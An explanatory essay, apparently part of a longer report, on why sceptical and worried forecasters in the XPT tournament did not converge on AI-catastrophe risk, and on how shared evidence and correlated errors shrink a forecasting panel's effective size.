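Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought extinction within a single lifetime was the extraordinary claim, because the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and found it extraordinary to think that people would be safe alongside something much more intelligent.

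One worried participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, described the resulting difference in reasoning as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Suppose a forecaster thinks that five things must all go wrong for AI to destroy humanity, and that each has a 60% chance of going wrong if the earlier ones have. The risk is then 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%. Another forecaster thinks that five things must all go right for humanity to survive, each with the same 60% chance. The chance of survival is then about 8%, and the risk is about 92%. Both multiply correctly, but they make opposite assumptions about whether humanity survives if one of their five conditions isn't met.

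The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, as some XPT forecasters had. This is reasonable, but it helps explain why debate in particular achieved so little. The worried participants were offering more arguments to people who didn't think such arguments were good evidence about the future, while the sceptics were citing historical base rates to people who thought AI would make them irrelevant. Real-world demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might do more to persuade the sceptics, who said these would affect their views.

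### Aumann's theorem and why it does not apply

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out this kind of disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem as showing that rational Bayesian agents must reach the same probabilities if they have the same priors and common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. A *prior* is the probability a person gives before seeing the evidence. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

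If two people start with the same prior and reason correctly, their forecasts can differ only because they have seen different evidence. Each can then infer something about the evidence they lack from the other's forecast, so they can't both be fully aware of the difference and leave their forecasts unchanged.

The assumption of identical priors fails most clearly here. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25%, and both then learn something three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The sceptic should move to about 0.3% and the expert to 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their disagreement has grown from about 25 percentage points to 50. To move a sceptic from 0.1% to the worried group's final 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming. Eight weeks of discussing arguments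 that have been public for years could hardly provide evidence that strong.

Common knowledge was also missing. In the XPT, strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so they didn't know how sceptical the others were. Participants also had to trust that the others were reasoning well and reporting their real beliefs. They weren't perfectly rational either, but only 2% of the conditional forecasts in the 2023 study were dropped for being logically incoherent, so inconsistency was probably a minor problem.

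A fixed difference in priors is a weaker defence than it may sound, because someone who learns that equally careful people had different priors can ask why their own are better. The conciliatory view holds that two equally reliable people who disagree should move toward each other. But the participants may not have regarded each other as equally reliable.

### Who counts as equally reliable?

Adam Elga points out that the equal weight view, which he defends, rarely requires people to compromise on large moral and political disputes. In his example, two friends disagree about abortion and about many connected questions, such as whether a fetus has rights and whether souls exist. Because each thinks the other is wrong about so many of these questions, neither considers the other equally likely to be right about abortion, even if they respect each other's intelligence.

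The dispute over AI has the same structure. The two groups disagreed about whether AI systems will tend to seek power, how quickly society absorbs new technology, how well governments will respond, and whether theoretical arguments are a good guide to the future. Someone in either group who thinks the other is wrong on all these points has a reason to discount its forecast, whether that is the worried experts' 20% or the sceptics' 0.12%.

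The crux scores suggest that many of them thought this way. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five prominent AI safety researchers will halve their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. If that happened, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. Learning the answer to this question would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Each group said it would learn more if its own side's forecasters or researchers changed their minds.

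Elga's point explains how both groups could keep nearly the same forecasts without being obviously irrational. But almost any opponent disagrees about some connected question, so a person who always applied it could avoid ever learning from opponents. It also gives a reader with no settled views on those questions no reason to discount either group. That reader can't adopt the sceptics' reasons for dismissing the experts without first deciding that the sceptics are right about how AI and society will behave.

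### Were they defending what they already believed?

A less flattering explanation from Karger and colleagues is that participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, more freely on questions where no result would soon embarrass them. They say this would make the lack of movement in the XPT less puzzling than if participants had weighed faint clues about the distant future like ideal Bayesians. In support, they report that the strong believers in AI risk who overestimated other people's long-range forecasts also made particularly extreme long-range forecasts themselves, but not extreme short-range ones.

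That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also has innocent explanations. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People who spend most of their time with others who worry about AI may overestimate how common that worry is, as McCluskey did.

The lack of feedback affects low forecasters too. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% for 2100 will never be embarrassed by a bad score, and someone known for sober judgement may be reluctant to predict the end of the world. The worried experts had careers and friendships that depended partly on the danger being real. Either group could have had motives for not changing their forecasts. But in the 2023 study, every worried participant who changed their forecast lowered it, which is hard to explain if they were only looking for support for their fears.

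### What the lack of movement says about the numbers

Stubbornness can make a forecast more useful. If the sceptics had raised their estimates to be polite, or because they were tired of arguing, a reader would have learned less about their own judgement from their final numbers. A reader also learns more from two groups that keep separate opinions than from two that copy each other.

But the sceptics' median was already 0.10% before the eight weeks began. If that number came from an assumption that the world changes slowly, the 80 hours of study added little support for the 0.12% at the end. The case for optimism treats the superforecasters' months of studying the arguments as a reason to trust them, but it's a weaker reason if hardly any argument could have changed their minds. They may instead have kept their forecasts because the arguments were weak. Both explanations predict the same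 lack of movement, so we can't tell from that which is right. The worried group's 25% also came before the discussion, so the same caution applies to it.

The study's conditional forecasts are shaky, but they may now be more useful than its headline figures because they show how the sceptics' low numbers depended on what they expected AI to do. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.5% if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and 1% if evaluators found the three dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030. If METR reports finding all three by then, a reader who trusts the sceptics should start from about 1%, eight times the 0.12% they gave in May 2023.

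## Does combining forecasts count shared reasons twice?

The XPT's headline figures are medians, and they carry authority partly because many people contributed to them. Asking 89 superforecasters about AI catastrophe instead of one reduces the chance of error only if they can make different mistakes. If all 89 had read the same few reports and reasoned about them in the same way, their median might be little more reliable than a handful of opinions.

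### Gurus and followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice should side with the majority when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it without checking it.

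Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Let X mean that one expert believes a claim H, and Y that another expert believes it too. Learning both multiplies the novice's odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The left fraction measures what the novice learns from the first expert, and the right fraction measures what the second expert's agreement adds. A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether H is true or false, so the right fraction is 1 divided by 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The right fraction is also 1 for someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

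The agreement counts only if the other person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The person may have separate evidence, as another eyewitness would, or may look for objections to the expert's reasons that the expert missed and agree only after answering them. XPT participants argued in teams, so those who tested their teammates' arguments this way added evidence to the median, unlike those who simply deferred.

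### Can a follower's opinion count?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) thinks Goldman's principle is false in general and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's prediction may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If several sensible people who know the meteorologist's record all rely on the prediction, a stranger has more reason to believe it.

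The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds a similar view, which Barnett describes and answers in *Belief Dependence*. In his example, a student cheating in a logic exam sees that Anna has given one answer and that Beth and Chad have given the opposite one. The student has also seen Chad copy from Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's agreement still supports Beth's answer if he relied on her *autonomously*, for example by checking her working or making sure she was good at logic before trusting her.

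Barnett accepts this but still holds that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. By his definition, Chad's opinion is wholly dependent on Beth's if someone who knew her answer could have been certain of his. If Chad might have found a mistake and disagreed, his agreement is informative.

When Beth and Chad agree, their answer is more likely to be right if Chad checks her work than if he just copies it. Suppose the question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, their shared answer has an 83% chance of being right. If he catches half of her mistakes, they would agree in eleven of twelve exams and be right in ten of those eleven, or 91%. If he worked alone and was as reliable as Beth, their shared answer would be right 96% of the time.

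Barnett's definition also covers people who have never met. He imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut, each right 90% of the time. One person uses the head method and says the chicken is female. Millions use the strut method and say it is male. If nobody can misapply either method, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions have all run the same test.

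If most superforecasters estimate AI risk by starting from how rarely the world changes drastically, they would reach similar low numbers even if the organisers had kept them apart. Keeping forecasters apart stops them from copying each other, but they can still share a method.

A wide spread of answers doesn't prove that they are independent, either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die for each answer. If he gets a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. His answers sometimes differ from hers and are usually right, but an observer who knows hers learns nothing from his except whether he rolled a six. Likewise, a forecaster who takes a published 5% and changes it to 4% or 7% on a whim makes a panel look more diverse without adding any information.

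### More jurors with the same evidence

An eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet is a reason to trust large panels. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and jurors err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With 89 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces the assumption of independence. In its model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Any body of evidence has a best interpretation, and each juror has a better than even chance of reaching it. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that interpretation, but its chance of reaching the truth only approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

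Adding jurors won't correct for misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind blew to a crime scene. If the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, the majority of the 89 jurors would be right about 78% of the time, and no jury of any size could do better than 80%. Dietrich and List write that even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction if the law requires more certainty than the evidence can provide.

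The same limit applies to a reader who starts with a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and hears that every member of an enormous panel expects none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence available in 2022 would have misled even an ideal judge 40% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and would have pointed to safety 90% of the time if none were. The reader's odds of catastrophe become 0.1 × 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.9, a probability of about 4.7%, and adding more forecasters cannot lower it further. A reader who already knows the evidence should move less, because that evidence already includes much of what the panel could add.

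Dietrich and List also explain why mistakes cluster. If an observer knows a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit, the observer should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence is probably misleading. Similarly, the XPT's superforecasters and experts both gave too little probability to the progress that AI systems went on to make.

The model simplifies forecasting, because forecasters give probabilities instead of votes and may know different things. It also makes the generous assumption that each juror probably reads the evidence correctly. If a shared habit makes most people misread the evidence in the same way, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict.

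### How many independent forecasters is a panel worth?

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with an *effective sample size*. Suppose the forecasters' errors are all equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. If each error has variance σ², the error of the average of n forecasts has variance

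σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 89 superforecasters and r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 88 × 0.2 = 18.6, so m is about 4.8. The table gives m for three of the groups whose forecasts appear in this debate. Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the columns show a range of possible values.

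| Group | Size | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI specialists | 32 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| XPT's superforecasters | 89 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| AI authors asked the general extinction question in 2023 | 1,321 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between panel members' errors is r, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent people, which is five when r is 0.2. At that correlation, the 1,321 AI authors are worth only slightly more than the 32 specialists. A panel of 32 with a correlation of only 0.05 would be worth more than twice as much as either group, so an organiser gains more by recruiting people who think differently than by enlarging the panel.

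A panel is still worth consulting when its effective number is small. Even at r = 0.5, averaging 89 forecasts halves the error variance of a single forecast. Agreement alone doesn't show that r is high, because r is the correlation between forecasters' errors, not their answers. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

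Some of the XPT forecasters' errors cancelled out on the questions that have resolved. Across these 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of a field of 100 forecasters to ahead of about 84 of them. There was also weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, which individual forecasters had failed to do. The median did not beat a forecast that extended the current trend.

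This is good evidence for using the XPT's medians instead of any single participant's number. But it doesn't give a value for r, because the Institute measured the gain against the spread of forecasters' accuracy scores. A median can also remove only errors that differ between people. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would still give an underestimate.

### A report that everyone has read

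Shared information can also get too much weight in an average. Suppose ten forecasters estimate how many years remain until some advance in AI. All of them have read the same report, which suggests 20 years, and each has also made one private observation that is as reliable as the report. The private observations average 40 years. Each forecaster sensibly gives the report and the private observation equal weight, so the group's average is

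½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30 years

There are eleven equally good pieces of evidence, the report and ten observations, so each should get a weight of 1/11. That gives (20 + 10 × 40) / 11, or about 38 years. Averaging the forecasts instead gives the report a weight of a half, because all ten forecasters used it, and each private observation a weight of a twentieth. Every forecaster reasoned correctly, but the average has about three times the error variance of the best estimate. The decision researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll call this the shared-information problem.

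In forecasts of AI risk, the shared report might be a well-known argument or the fact that humanity has survived so far. If this shared information is misleading, the panel members' private knowledge will offset too little of the error. The average can then be too high or too low, depending on what the shared information suggests.

### Multiplying the same evidence

Multiplying forecasters' updates together counts their shared evidence once for each forecaster. Averaging their forecasts doesn't, though it still gives the shared evidence too much weight. Suppose two forecasters each start with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. They share evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, and each also has separate private evidence with a ratio of 1/2. Each therefore multiplies the odds by 1/10, gets odds of 1 to 90, and reports 1.1%.

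A reader who treats the two reports as independent will multiply the original odds by 1/10 twice, which gives 1 to 900, or 0.11%. But this counts the shared evidence twice. The correct calculation uses it once:

1/9 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/180

Odds of 1 to 180 are a probability of 0.55%, five times the reader's figure. The median of the two reports, 1.1%, is twice the correct answer because it doesn't account for the forecasters' different private evidence.

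People who combine forecasts sometimes correct for this by pushing the average toward 0% or 100%, for example by raising the odds to some power above 1. The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In each case in the table, both forecasters report 1.1%, and only the overlap in their evidence changes.

| Evidence behind the two reports of 1.1% | Correct combined estimate | Power that gives it |
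|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1.1% | 1 |
| A shared ratio of 1/5 and a private ratio of 1/2 each | 0.55% | 1.15 |
| All private | 0.11% | 1.51 |

If an analyst assumed that the forecasters shared no information and used a power of 1.51, when in fact they shared all of it, the estimate would be ten times too low. A power that worked well on questions where forecasters had different information could therefore produce a falsely reassuring number on a question where they mostly read the same arguments. The XPT's 0.38% and 2.13% are plain medians, so they don't have this particular fault. Someone who argues that the true figure must be even lower because so many superforecasters independently gave low forecasts makes the same mistake informally.

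Combining alarming forecasts can also count shared evidence twice. If two forecasters start at 10%, and the shared evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5 and each private piece a ratio of 2, both arrive at 53%. Multiplying both updates gives 92%, but the correct answer is 69%, because the shared evidence should count only once.

### What the XPT's forecasters had in common

Participants began with some of the same numbers. A reader of the tournament's materials reported that the background information on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%.

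This list may have pushed the forecasts up or down. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%, far below the list's most common figure of 5%, so if the list pulled them toward that figure, their median would have been even lower without it. But one participant, who had put extinction at 22%, suspected that others took Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% as the view of the most worried people and didn't want to go above it, in which case the list kept forecasts down. Either effect would have made participants' errors more correlated.

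They also shared ways of breaking down the problem. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast, multiplying probabilities for his premises but using their own numbers. Forecasters who do this can reach very different totals and still share an error, because if the premises leave out a way for AI to cause a catastrophe, all their estimates will too.

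The participants then spent months in discussion. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for teams that would write explanations that could persuade others "in the right direction". Discussion spreads information, which makes each forecast better, but it also makes the forecasts more alike. In the XPT, this convergence may have been modest on the main risks, because Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts. Most of the similarity within each group probably existed before the discussion began.

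Reciprocal scoring gave participants another reason to think about each other's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* anticipated that forecasters might see a question about an event and a question about other people's forecasts of it as "two variants of the same question". Anyone who did could easily have reported the consensus they expected as their own belief.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Members of a group predicting each other unusually well is a warning sign by Barnett's definition, but it doesn't prove that they share mistakes, because good forecasters who reason correctly will also predict each other well.

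*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggested avoiding overlap between questions by looking for early warning signs that are each strongly connected to a long-run risk but have little correlation with one another. The same standard would make sense for choosing forecasters. A panel of superforecasters, who share training and a community, is unlikely to meet it, and so is a panel of people who became worried about AI by reading the same authors.

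### Several panels, or one panel several times?

A reader who treats low estimates from different studies as separate confirmations may count the same reasons more than once. Suppose a reader starts at a 10% probability of catastrophe and halves the odds once for the XPT's superforecasters, once for the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up, and once for the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reader ends up at 1.4%. If all three results reflect the same evidence and the same way of reading it, the reader should have halved the odds only once, which gives 5.3%.

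The follow-up adds the least new evidence, because all eleven of its sceptics came from the XPT and the organisers picked them for their low forecasts. Citing both the XPT's 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% partly counts the same people twice. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report may be better separate evidence, since Good Judgment recruited them for a different project. But they forecast in the same months as the XPT's participants, came from the same community of superforecasters, and worked through an argument that some XPT participants were also using.

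The high estimates overlap in similar ways. The XPT's AI experts, the follow-up's worried group and Samotsvety all had ties to the effective altruism movement or to Open Philanthropy. A reader who starts at 10% and doubles the odds once for each group would reach 47%, but if all three rely on the same arguments, the reader should double the odds only once, which gives 18%.

Worried people may also overestimate how many others agree with them, as strong believers in AI risk did in the XPT. If they treat agreement as evidence, this will make them too confident even before they account for shared reasons. Both groups in the 2023 study also said they would give more weight to changes of mind on their own side, where people are most likely to share sources and mistakes.

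The problem is extreme with AI forecasters. For AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute allows only one model from each model family, which should reduce the overlap. But at launch two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide as much information as 1.6 independent models. The highest forecast for 2050 was five times the lowest, so the models do not simply agree. Still, all four were trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, and they can look up earlier forecasts.

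AIRO's figure for AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost the same as the XPT experts' 12%. The experts' forecasts and arguments had been public for three years when the models answered, so the match is not independent confirmation of the experts. A low forecast from such a model would not be independent support for the superforecasters either.

### How to measure the overlap

Researchers could estimate r for short-range forecasts from the 38 questions that already have answers. For each pair of participants, they could calculate how closely the two people's errors matched, separately for AI and for other subjects. The questions due in 2030 will add more data. Forecasts about 2100 probably have more error in common than short-range ones, because forecasters know fewer separate facts about that date.

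XPT participants made their first forecasts alone, so comparing those with their later forecasts gives an estimate of the effect of discussion. If a team's answers to a resolved question moved closer together and their median became more accurate, the team probably exchanged useful information. If the answers converged but the median did not become more accurate, the members were probably deferring to each other.

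It would take an experiment to find out how much the background material mattered. Organisers could give a list of earlier estimates to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters. The difference between the two groups' medians would show how far the list shifts forecasts. The same test is easy to run on AI models, which could forecast with and without access to pages that mention the XPT or LEAP.

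The predictions that participants made about each other could also help. In the example of the ten forecasters, suppose each one also predicts the group's average. Everyone knows that the others have read the report, but has to guess what they observed privately. A forecaster whose own observation was 40 years estimates 30, and for lack of anything better uses 30 as a guess at the others' observations. The forecaster then predicts that the others will average 20 and 30, for an answer of 25. Across the group, the average estimate is 30 and the average prediction is 25. The predictions lean further toward the report than the estimates do, and in this simple model an analyst can use the gap to recover the average private observation:

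3 × 30 − 2 × 25 = 40 years

Giving the report and the ten observations equal weight then produces the correct 38 years. Palley and Soll developed methods that use people's predictions of each other's estimates in this way. The XPT collected both participants' own estimates and their predictions of others' estimates for its long-run questions, so researchers could try something similar on the forecasts of AI catastrophe. They would have to allow for people who misjudge what others believe, and for participants earning money for their predictions of others but not for their own estimates.

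Future panels could ask each forecaster for the two or three reasons that most affect their estimate, and what the estimate would be without each one. If 60 of 89 superforecasters said their estimates would rise from below 1% to 5% without the argument that society will react in time, readers could focus on that argument. Readers who rejected it would know which forecasts to disregard.
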